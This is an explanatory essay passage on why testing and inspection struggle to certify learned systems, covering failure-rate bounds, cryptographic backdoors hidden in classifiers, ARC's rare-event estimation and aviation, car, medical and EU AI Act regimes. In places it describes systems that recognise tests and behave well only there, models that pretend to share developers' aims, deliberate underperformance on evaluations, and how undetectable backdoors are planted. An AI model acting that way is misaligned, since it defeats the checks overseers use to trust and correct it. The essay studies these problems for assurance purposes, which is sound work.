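In practice he does have a reason, because a network can't produce every table and training doesn't pick among them at random. The simplest neural network is a single unit that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs yes if the sum passes a threshold. Whatever its parameters, it can produce fewer than 2⁴⁰⁰ of the tables, and with so few candidates he can learn much more from the tests. A candidate that is wrong about at least 1% of applicants passes n random tests with probability at most 0.99ⁿ. Multiplying this by 2⁴⁰⁰ gives an upper limit on the chance that any such candidate passes, and the limit drops below 5% at about 28,000 tests. If the unit passes them all, he can be fairly confident that it is right about more than 99% of applicants, even if he never looks at its weights.

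Larger networks can produce far more tables, and a large enough one can produce them all, so this kind of counting stops helping. Training then narrows the set because it tends to find functions that treat similar inputs similarly. Researchers only partly understand this tendency, but it is strong, and without it ALVINN could not have driven 21 miles on images it had never seen. It is still no guarantee, because it also led ALVINN to steer by the grass.

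Even the guarantee for a single unit allows errors on 1% of the applicants, which is more than 10,000 people, and nobody knows which ones. Adding an exception for one person takes only one extra unit, which can recognise a single combination of the 20 facts and reverse the answer for it. A thousand random tests have about one chance in a thousand of hitting that combination. A tendency towards simple functions makes such an exception unlikely to arise by accident, but it does not stop someone from adding one deliberately.

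Barez and colleagues use underdetermination to argue for examining a model's internals. They write that two models with identical input-output behaviour may produce it in radically different ways, one using robust features and the other brittle shortcuts. As with the four steering networks, this matters to an operator only if the models behave differently on some untested input. Barez and colleagues add that test questions often leak into the training data, and that even one copy of a benchmark there can inflate a model's score. A model that has memorised the answers to 1,000 tests will pass them all, but its behaviour on other inputs remains as uncertain as before.

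### What a run without failures proves

A tester can learn more if he stops asking about particular cases and asks only how often the system fails. The number of possible tables then doesn't matter, because he has one finished system in front of him and tries it on cases he picks at random. If it fails on a random case with probability p, and the cases are independent, it gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the value of p for which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

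(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is approximately −p when p is small. After 1,000 clean trials, the limit is therefore 0.3%. A system that fails three times in a thousand would still pass all 1,000 trials about one time in twenty. No clean run, however long, brings the limit to zero, and lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many trials.

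| Claim | Testing needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| At most 1 wrong answer in 1,000 | 3,000 answers |
| At most 77 injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| At most 1 catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

The road figures are the 2013 rates for American drivers given in *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. A test fleet could plausibly drive far enough to test the injury rate. For deaths, 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have to go about 12.5 years without killing anyone, and this would show only that they are probably no worse than human drivers. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, because about 96 deaths would have to occur. By 2015 Google's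 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. By the same formula, that record was compatible with a death rate about 200 times the human one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety with respect to deaths and injuries.

The last row gives the usual target for catastrophic failures in civil aviation. Three billion hours is about 342,000 years, so a thousand aircraft would have to fly continuously for more than three centuries. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, made this argument about flight software in the early 1990s.

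A chatbot is easier to test than an aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and can afford three million automated conversations. But even if they all go well, the upper limit on the failure rate is still one in a million. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day could then have 100 failures a day. How serious that is depends on what a failure involves.

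The formula ignores everything except the driving record. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects to Kalra and Paddock on this ground. It argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. Suppose a car is either a good one that kills someone once in a billion miles or a bad one that does so once in ten million. The probability of driving ten million miles without a death is 0.99 for the good car and 0.37 for the bad one. If the car does this, an observer who had been 50% sure that it was good should now be 73% sure, and one who had been 99% sure should be 99.6% sure. Most of the second observer's confidence came from sources other than the test drive. These could include knowledge of the car's internal states, careful engineering,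 simulation and experience with similar cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* adds that strong claims remain hard to prove with this approach too.

### When the bound stops applying

Even the modest limit of 3/n holds only under conditions that apply to any record of results, and a learned system can easily violate them. The trials must be independent, but a thousand rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Barez and colleagues point out that if a model keeps learning after release, the evaluation describes an earlier version of it.

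If distribution shift makes no input more than c times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in the tests. With a million tests without a failure and a c of 1,000, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from three in a million in the tests to three in a thousand in use. But if some input that occurs in use can never occur in the tests, no finite c exists, and the tests set no limit on the failure rate in use.

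A system that recognises tests causes a similar problem. Suppose it misbehaves at rate p in use, but recognises a fraction r of tests and behaves well on those. Testers then see failures at the rate p·(1 − r), so a clean run of n tests only shows that p is below about 3/(n·(1 − r)). If the system recognises 99% of the tests, a million of them provide only as much evidence as ten thousand it doesn't recognise. If it recognises them all, no number of tests will reveal the misbehaviour. AIcrowd, a platform for programming contests, cites this problem as a motive for a contest on reading networks from the inside, saying that a sufficiently capable system is unlikely to fall for an obvious trap. How well released models can recognise tests is an empirical question.

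### Backdoors that no efficient examiner can find

A result in cryptography shows that inspection may also miss a rare failure that testing can't find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company wants a secret way to get any application approved, perhaps by changing the last few digits of the amount requested, so that it can sell this service to applicants. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back. The paper examines whether the bank can also discover the backdoor.

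Goldwasser and colleagues first show how to put a backdoor into any classifier using digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which its owner uses to sign messages, and a public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not forge one. The company treats part of each application as a message and part as a possible signature, and adds a small checker that runs beside the classifier. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the classifier's answer. Hardly any ordinary application contains a valid signature, so the classifier remains as accurate as before.

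They prove that no efficient examiner with black-box access can distinguish this classifier from the original. An examiner is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved this assumption, but most of modern cryptography depends on it. The backdoor is also hard to copy. Someone who has seen many doctored applications succeed still can't produce a new one.

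The zero-failure bound remains perfectly true here, but it covers random applications, and the bank's attackers won't choose theirs at random.

With white-box access, a careful examiner might notice the checker, since Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide it in the weights and a loan classifier has no use for one. The examiner still couldn't find an input that triggers it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, even with a full description of the backdoored one. The bank could thus have grounds to reject the classifier after inspecting it, without learning what the backdoor does.

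The other construction defeats inspection as well, but the proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random and never change. Training adjusts only the output layer. The company follows the bank's training procedure exactly, using the data the bank supplied. It tampers only with the random numbers, which it draws so that they contain a secret pattern. Adding that pattern to any input reverses the network's answer. Even with every weight and all the training data, an examiner has no efficient way to determine whether the network has been tampered with.

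For one version of this network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Cryptographers already rely on this assumption to protect data against future quantum computers. For another version, built from units that output zero when their input is negative, the proof assumes that the planted clique problem is hard. This is roughly like trying to find a hidden group of people who all know one another in an enormous crowd where all other acquaintances are random.

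| | Signature checker, in any classifier | Secret pattern in random weights, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumption** | One-way functions exist | Lattice problems, or planted clique, are hard |
| **Examiner who can only run the system** | Can't detect it | Can't detect it |
| **Examiner who can read every weight** | May notice the checker, but can't find an input that triggers it | Can't detect it |

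These theorems concern a trainer who understands cryptography and deliberately plants a backdoor. They give no reason to think that ordinary training produces anything like it. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept. Engineers normally go on to train all the layers of a network, and whether the secret pattern would survive that is an open question. The signature checker can survive, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, at about the same size, so that further training of the usual kind leaves the network unchanged. A carelessly planted backdoor may also be quite visible to someone who examines the network's internals, and how often examiners find real backdoors has to be measured by experiment.

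If these assumptions hold, the theorems show that no set of tests and no efficient inspection can certify in general that a classifier is free of backdoors, or that small changes to an input can't flip its answer. Even if a training method guaranteed the second property, a dishonest trainer could deliver a counterfeit classifier whose answer on any input could be flipped by a small change, and an examiner with black-box access couldn't tell it from one trained by that method.

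Goldwasser and colleagues discuss several other defences that don't require the bank to find the backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a cryptographic proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. This protects a client who is only renting computers, but it is much harder to apply when the client is paying for the company's expertise and so can't prescribe the procedure. The bank could also blur each input, for instance by running the classifier on several slightly altered copies and averaging the answers. If the trigger is in the last two digits of the loan amount, rounding to the nearest hundred dollars would remove it. But a company that knows how much the bank will round can put the trigger in digits that survive the rounding, and more blurring makes the classifier less accurate. Goldwasser returned to this approach with other colleagues in a 2025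 paper on removing backdoors without detecting them.

The bank can use all of these defences without understanding the network, because they depend on knowing where the weights came from or on controlling the inputs. To that extent they support the view that engineers can get safety from sources other than understanding, though they don't give complete protection either.

### Estimating rare failures from the weights

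The undetectable backdoor is a worst case, and most dangerous behaviour probably won't be protected by cryptography. When it isn't, designers who understand a system's internals might be able to estimate how likely a failure is before anyone has seen it happen, which tests can't do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, has been trying to formalise this idea mathematically.

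In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear in random samples, given a model and an exact description of its inputs. They tested two approaches on small language models. The first, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects for how much more common the search makes them. For example, if the search makes a kind of input 1,000 times as common as it really is, and 5% of all sampled inputs are of that kind and produce the output, they contribute 0.005% to the estimated probability.

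The other approach, activation extrapolation, uses the numbers inside the model. If a model produces a certain word whenever an internal score exceeds 5, and the scores in 10,000 ordinary runs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the word will almost certainly not have appeared in those runs. But if the scores follow a bell curve, they exceed 5 about once in 3.5 million runs, so the tester can estimate the probability of an event he has never observed.

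Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling, which depends on choosing inputs well, did better than extrapolation, which uses the model's activations. But importance sampling fails if the search can't find an input that produces the output, and a signature backdoor is designed to make that search hopeless.

Extrapolation has the opposite weakness. It can work without finding the input, but only if the scores are as regular as they look. If one input in 100,000 contains a trigger that pushes the score to 10, the scores from 10,000 runs will probably still resemble a bell curve, and the estimate will be too low by a factor of about 35. A paper published in July 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describes this difficulty in a more refined method. For outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, the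 method splits each set of activations into the part that affects the chosen word and the rest, then recombines parts from different runs, so 10,000 runs yield 100 million combinations. The method treats the two parts as independent, but the calculation only guarantees that they are uncorrelated, so the estimate can be biased if the activations don't follow a bell curve.

ARC then turned to much simpler networks and a stricter goal, set out in *Competing with sampling*. It wanted to predict a network's average output from the weights alone, more accurately than sampling could with the same amount of computation. A single unit shows how this is possible. Suppose it computes z = 0.6·x₁ + 0.8·x₂, and the inputs are independent and follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Then z also follows a bell curve, with variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so it exceeds 5 once in 3.5 million cases. This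 is the same figure as before, but calculated from the weights without running the unit.

Deeper networks are harder, because once a unit has replaced its negative values with zeros, its output no longer follows a bell curve. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, handle this by describing the activations at each layer with numbers called cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the next give the spread and the way units vary together, and the later ones measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm uses the weights to calculate the first layer's cumulants from those of the inputs, then continues layer by layer to the output. Tracking more cumulants generally takes more computation and, in wide networks, gives a more accurate answer.

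They tested it on rare events using networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs of the network. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, its typical error was under 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would produce no such event 99 times in 100, and the other time it would overestimate the probability a hundredfold. The algorithm outperformed sampling and the other methods they compared it with until the probability of the events fell to nearly one in 57 million.

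Accuracy at such low probabilities would help with distribution shift. If a disaster has a probability of one in a trillion on the test distribution, its probability will be at most one in a billion even if some inputs become up to a thousand times more common. No realistic number of tests without a disaster could establish that margin. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would also like to use the estimates in training, by adjusting the weights directly to make the disaster less likely. Ordinary training can't do this for an event that never occurs while the model is being trained. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* argues that good estimates for the most advanced models should make it possible to catch a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, even if it behaves well on every training input.

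The present result is very far from that one. The networks in the experiment were random and untrained, and their inputs followed a known formula. In trained networks, the departures from a bell curve that the algorithm currently ignores may be the ones that matter. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the remaining step to be much harder. It writes that merely matching sampling on most of the larger models in *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny trained models, would be "a major research breakthrough", and one of those larger models has 432 parameters. The method also works less well on deeper networks, and at eight hidden layers its most detailed version did worse than sampling. Even where the method needs fewer arithmetic operations than sampling, it often takes longer to run, because ARC hasn't tried to optimise it for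 real hardware.

An estimate of this kind also needs a definition of what it is estimating. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and lists a mathematically exact way of scoring outcomes as one of the ingredients. The definition might be simple for a steering network, but for a system that advises people or writes software, it may be as hard to supply as anything else in the plan.

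To account for the further limit set by undetectable backdoors, Wu and colleagues conjecture that methods based on a network's weights can match any other way of estimating its behaviour only if they also receive a record of how the weights were trained or chosen. ARC has a related conjecture, roughly that if a network has a property too improbable to be a coincidence, there is an explanation of it short enough for a computer to check. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes a class of random networks on which to study this conjecture. Such an explanation might exist but be too hard to find. The secret pattern is a short explanation of the backdoored loan network, and the company that planted it could disclose it, but nobody can efficiently extract it from the weights if the lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers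 think.

Success would also not give designers understanding in the ordinary sense. The algorithm takes in millions of weights and outputs a probability, and a designer who reads that probability may know no more than before about what the network's units represent. ARC calls the method mechanistic because it works from the network's mechanism, but only a computer program has to follow that mechanism. If ARC's plan worked, this kind of assurance would require access to the network's internals but not human understanding of them.

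In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd opened the problem to the public with the White-Box Estimation Challenge, in which entrants receive the weights of random networks and must predict their average outputs using a fixed amount of computation. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, which has $100,000 in prizes and closes on 17 October 2026, the organisers switched to networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units to make methods like ARC's more competitive. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo, an entrant who uses such a method, reported standing around tenth while that phase was still running and listed 25 modifications that hadn't worked. ARC's executive director, who returned to the organisation in 2026 to push this research forward,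 calls it "an ambitious bet" in *returning to arc*.

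## What regulated industries require engineers to know

Aviation, road transport and medicine have long had procedures for deciding whether a machine or treatment is safe enough to use, and their regulators are now adapting these procedures to learned components. None of them requires a complete explanation of how a network works. Aviation comes closest, because its rules for ordinary software are based on the assumption that engineers can account for every line of code.

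### Aircraft

Suppose an aircraft must sound a horn if it descends below 1,000 feet with its landing gear up. Under DO-178C, the standard for software in commercial aircraft, engineers write this as a requirement, break it into more detailed requirements and then write the code, perhaps a single line that checks the altitude and the gear. They record which requirement each piece of code serves and which tests check that requirement. If a piece of code serves no requirement, they have to remove it or justify it. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition, here the altitude and the gear position, can change the result by itself.

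*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) attributes aviation's safety record to the habit of specifying and understanding every step. It also notes that DO-178C treats testing as only one part of verification.

Engineers can't trace an individual weight in a neural network to a requirement it serves. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run doesn't help either. An ordinary program skips much of its code on any one run, so this measure shows which parts remain untested. But nearly every unit in a network takes part in every computation, so the first test image gives almost complete coverage while providing almost no evidence that the network works correctly.

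The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a substitute called learning assurance, described most fully in a concept paper of March 2024. It aims to provide adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements and works on data it was not trained on. A developer must define the operational domain in detail, which for a landing camera might include the runways, distances, weather and light in which it will work, and then show that the training data represent this domain. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, EASA also wants numerical limits on how much performance may drop on new data, and evidence that the model behaves stably throughout the domain, including in rare conditions. The paper argues that statistical testing alone can't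 satisfy these objectives.

Engineers who can't trace the code have to account for the data and the training instead. EASA describes this as opening the black box "as much as practicable". It expects that this will sometimes not be enough, and its framework then calls for measures against the remaining risk. The framework also separates two kinds of explanation. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators want details of the model's inner workings, while a pilot needs a timely explanation, in terms that suit the job, of how the system reached its result.

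Under the concept paper, EASA will initially accept no learned components at its top two levels of criticality, where a failure could contribute to a catastrophe or come close to one. It excludes them because there are no accepted ways yet to meet some of the hardest objectives. For models trained without labelled examples, the highest level it will accept is much lower. The guidance covers only models that stay frozen after approval. EASA thus permits imperfect understanding only where a failure would be tolerable.

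None of this is binding law yet. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), and it planned a second proposal for 2026 to build them into the rules for particular parts of aviation. In June 2026 it released a draft third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August, which adds systems that learn by trial and error and operations in which the human may be remote or absent. In a paper for a conference of regulators in September, EASA (2026) listed questions that an authority might ask an applicant about the system's intended function, its limits, the choice of data, the test evidence, the human role and monitoring after release. An applicant could answer all of them satisfactorily without telling the regulator what any individual unit in the network does.

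Existing certification rules still apply, but they suit machine learning poorly. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* finds the current specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for such systems. An international working group is writing a technical standard, ED-324/ARP6983, that will draw heavily on DO-178C. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) expects regulators to accept the new standard as a way of complying.

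Engineers can sometimes prove things about a network that nobody understands. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* notes that a program called Reluplex checked ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Such a program takes a range of inputs, such as every situation in which the other aircraft is far away, and uses the network's weights to establish whether any input in that range could produce a sharp turn. This covers every case in the range, including those no tester would try. But somebody has to write down the property. This is easy for ACAS Xu because its inputs are a handful of numbers such as distance and angle, but nobody knows how to define "a picture of a runway in haze" as a range of pixel values. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an older essay from an AI safety institute, quotes the computer scientist John Fox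 on a further limit, which is that such proofs are only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions of use.

Valentin and colleagues tried to give EASA some evidence from inside a network. Their network locates the four corners of a runway in a photograph taken on approach, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. They accept that they can't fully explain the mechanism, and ask only whether the network relies on the runway itself or on incidental features of the pictures, such as colour and haze.

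They rewrote the network's activations as combinations of 512 recurring patterns. The pictures came from two flight simulators or renderers and two satellite services, so they could measure how often each pattern occurred in each source. They labelled the half that occurred most evenly across the sources "content" and the other half "style". The final layer placed 82% of its weight on content. They also built an alarm that checks for 34 of the patterns and rejects a picture if too few are present. Given one picture with a runway and one without, the alarm rates the one with the runway higher 96% of the time.

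The alarm is a plausible safety device, but the 82% is weaker evidence than it seems. A second network, trained from scratch, placed 80% of its weight on content, yet its errors were more than 50% larger, so the score doesn't separate the better network from the worse one. The labelling is also crude. A strip of grass that ran beside the runway equally often in all four sources would count as content, and a network that relied on it would pass. ALVINN's reliance on grass would have passed this check on any collection of roads with grassy verges. The alarm was tested on pictures with no runway at all, which is about the easiest version of the task.

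### Cars

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves a driverless car before it goes on the road, though some states, including California, require permits. The main federal duty specific to automated driving is to report crashes. In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, which is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it. Manufacturers that follow it derive safety requirements for the learned component from those of the whole vehicle, set requirements for the data, analyse how the component could fall short, test it and monitor it in use. They then assemble the results into an argument that the component is safe enough, but they don't have to explain the network's internal algorithm.

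An argument of this kind, with its evidence, is called a safety case. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses one to decide whether to release each new version of its system. The company checks the vehicle's design, driving and operations against limits set in advance. Its public crash record comes after release, and Waymo says explicitly that the record doesn't establish what is safe enough.

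The record is nevertheless the best evidence that a largely opaque learned system can do a dangerous job well. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The comparison group is all human drivers in the same areas on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Approximate number: Waymo / expected of humans |
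|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3 / 58 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 183 / 1,024 |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 80 / 437 |

The numbers in the last column are calculated from Waymo's percentages. Three serious crashes are few enough for luck to matter. With the usual method for rare events, a count of three fits a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85%, which would still be a very large improvement, to 99%.

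The comparison has other weaknesses, and they don't all favour Waymo. The police never hear of many human crashes. Waymo corrects for this in its figures for all injuries but not for serious injuries or airbags, which probably makes human drivers look better than they are. On the other hand, a crash counts as serious only if a police report confirms it, and Waymo can't always get the report in time. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, and the cities get hardly any snow. The human group includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures don't show how Waymo compares with a careful, sober driver. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed earlier version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles. Waymo's researchers developed the method, but the crash data are public and outsiders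 can repeat the calculation.

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough to compare them with human drivers'. Its mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths. At the national rate they used, human drivers would have had about three fatalities over Waymo's distance, and a count of one or five could easily be due to chance. Those miles were also driven by many versions of the software.

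A fleet with a good crash record can still have an obvious fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars were passing stopped school buses in Austin. Cameras on the buses had recorded the violations, some of which happened after Waymo sent out a first correction. The violations reportedly injured nobody, so they did not appear in the injury figures. People outside the company noticed the fault by watching the cars, and Waymo could then change the whole fleet's software.

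### Medical devices and unexplained treatments

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading images. Under long-standing rules, the manufacturer of a high-risk device must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. The manufacturer of a moderate-risk device can usually show instead that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

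FDA guidance, which doesn't bind manufacturers, explains what this means for a learned system. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft of January 2025, the agency recommends that a manufacturer describe the model's inputs, outputs, architecture and training, show where the data came from, report performance for relevant groups of patients, and plan how to monitor the device in use. Following these recommendations takes considerable knowledge of how the model was developed, but a manufacturer could do so without knowing which features of a scan the network responds to. Under separate final guidance, a manufacturer can get the FDA's agreement in advance to certain future changes to the model and to the tests that each changed version must pass. This makes the FDA more permissive than EASA, whose guidance so far covers only frozen models.

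American law rewards explanation in one case. Since 2016, certain software that advises doctors has been exempt from regulation as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice and so needn't rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify. A doctor's ability to check the reasoning can therefore replace the proof that the regulator would otherwise require that the product works, while a manufacturer whose product gives no reasons has to supply that proof.

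Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defended something close to this arrangement in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of why it works. London thinks they were right, because they had evidence that the treatments helped. He argues that medical knowledge of mechanisms is often patchy or wrong, and that a plausible explanation can give doctors false confidence in a harmful treatment. Insisting on an explainable algorithm when a less explainable one is more accurate could therefore lead to avoidable deaths. But he does want algorithms to be carefully validated for a specific use, with limits on using them for anything else.

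The history of heart medicine supports his warning. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, and in the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs to suppress them. The mechanism seemed clear, and the drugs did suppress the irregular beats. But when researchers finally compared two of these drugs with a placebo in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients on the drugs died more than twice as often.

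Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, makes a similar argument about software in general. He says that validation and experiment do much more to make a system understandable than detailed explanations of its mechanism do, and that people who deploy a system without establishing that it suits its purpose commit malpractice. But his own example shows how hard it is to ignore the mechanism. He imagines a model that judges borrowers by their clothes, which do correlate with income, and says a proper evaluation should reject it. Evaluators can do that only if they find out that the model uses clothes. They could find out without looking inside the model, by changing only the clothes in an application, but only if they already suspected that clothes mattered.

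That difficulty arose in practice in the 1990s, when the computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. He and his colleagues described the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). A neural network was the most accurate model. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it rated the one who died as the higher risk 86% of the time, against 77% for logistic regression, a simple statistical method. But another model trained on the same records, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

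Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospitals knew this and usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they did better than the average pneumonia patient. Suppose pneumonia kills 10% of ordinary patients and would kill 20% of asthmatics under ordinary care, but intensive care cuts this to 5%. A model trained on the hospitals' records will predict a 5% risk of death for asthmatics, which matches their death rate in the records, including those held back for testing. If a hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, it will send the asthmatics home first, and 20% of them will die.

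Caruana concluded that the neural network had surely learned the same pattern, and he advised against using it. He could have removed asthma from the data, but he worried about similar patterns that the readable model hadn't revealed. The 2015 paper returned to the problem with a model that draws a separate curve for almost every factor. It was about as accurate as the opaque alternatives on these data, and it showed that chest pain and heart disease, like asthma, misleadingly appeared beneficial. Advocates of readable models for high-stakes decisions, such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, now often cite the case.

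Researchers found the fault by reading a different model of the same data and applying medical knowledge, though, not by looking inside the neural network. The case also doesn't refute London, as long as "validation" means testing what happens to patients when doctors use the model. A trial of that kind would have exposed the problem, but some asthmatics would have been harmed. Testing the model's accuracy on old records would have missed it, and manufacturers often rely on such tests because trials are slow and expensive.

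For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech, Marcus Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from one system and only about 1% from the other, so a network that could tell the hospitals apart could score well without using any information from the lungs. Ranking the pooled images by hospital system alone would have put a pneumonia case above a healthy one 86% of the time (counting ties as half). On the same measure, the network trained on both systems scored 93% on new images from those systems, but only about 82% on images from a third.

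The researchers discovered from that drop that something was wrong, and they needed only images from elsewhere to detect it. To find the cause, they trained a network to identify the hospital from the image, which it did with over 99.9% accuracy. They also used a method that highlights the parts of an image that influenced the result. Some of the highlighted areas were in the corners, where radiographers place metal markers that differ between hospitals. This supported their explanation, although highlighting an area doesn't establish how the network used it.

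A hospital that had tested the network on its own patients would have learned most of what it needed to know without the highlighting. Testing at a new hospital works when the misleading clue varies from place to place. The asthma pattern is harder to catch this way because other hospitals also send asthmatics to intensive care, so the model would have scored well at all of them.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

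The EU's AI Act covers many industries. Article 13 requires developers to make the operation of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, tested accuracy, limitations and the circumstances in which it may cause harm. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

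Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, notice when it behaves abnormally, avoid trusting it too much, interpret its output, and override or stop it. As Wiener wanted, they must have information about the system as well as a way to turn it off. But capacities and limitations are facts about what a system can do, and someone could know them thoroughly without knowing anything about its activations.

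The technical file for regulators requires slightly more detail. Under an annex to the Act, the developer must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, what the system is designed to optimise, and the relevance of the different parameters. No developer of a large network could meet the last requirement if it were read literally, so regulators will presumably accept an account of the main design choices.

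These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will not apply directly to aircraft or cars, but the regulators of those products must take them into account, which is why EASA issued NPA 2025-07.

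The duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them (including by adversarial testing), reduce the serious risks they find, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply.

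The code's safety chapter concentrates on what a model can do, what it tends to do and what harm could follow. It asks developers to define in advance how much risk they will accept, then test whether a model exceeds that limit. Test methods include red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, and studies of how much the model helps someone attempting something dangerous. The code also asks developers to guard against a model that deceives its evaluators, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test. Evaluators should have adequate access, which can include the model's activations where appropriate. The emerging safety measures mentioned in the code include ways to make transparent a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. A developer can follow the code without explaining the model's mechanism, but the code evidently does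 not treat outputs alone as always enough.

### How far the precedents reach

These industries show that society can reasonably use a system nobody fully understands, but it sets conditions for doing so, and a general-purpose model meets them poorly.

The evidence for a drug covers particular patients and doses, and Waymo's covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas. In both cases, somebody can state those limits and enforce them. Doctors may prescribe a drug for a condition outside its approval, but they know that the evidence doesn't cover that use. A chatbot that answers any question from anybody is operating outside its evidence most of the time. A company that uses the same model only to sort its invoices can set limits and test within them, so drugs and Waymo are fairly good precedents for that use.

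They also depend on people noticing failures while there is still time to correct them. A crash is obvious, and a placebo-controlled trial can reveal extra deaths that no individual doctor would notice. Bad advice from a chatbot may never reach anyone who could recognise the pattern. If the first failure is a catastrophe, correcting the system afterwards is too late, and this is roughly where EASA sets its limit.

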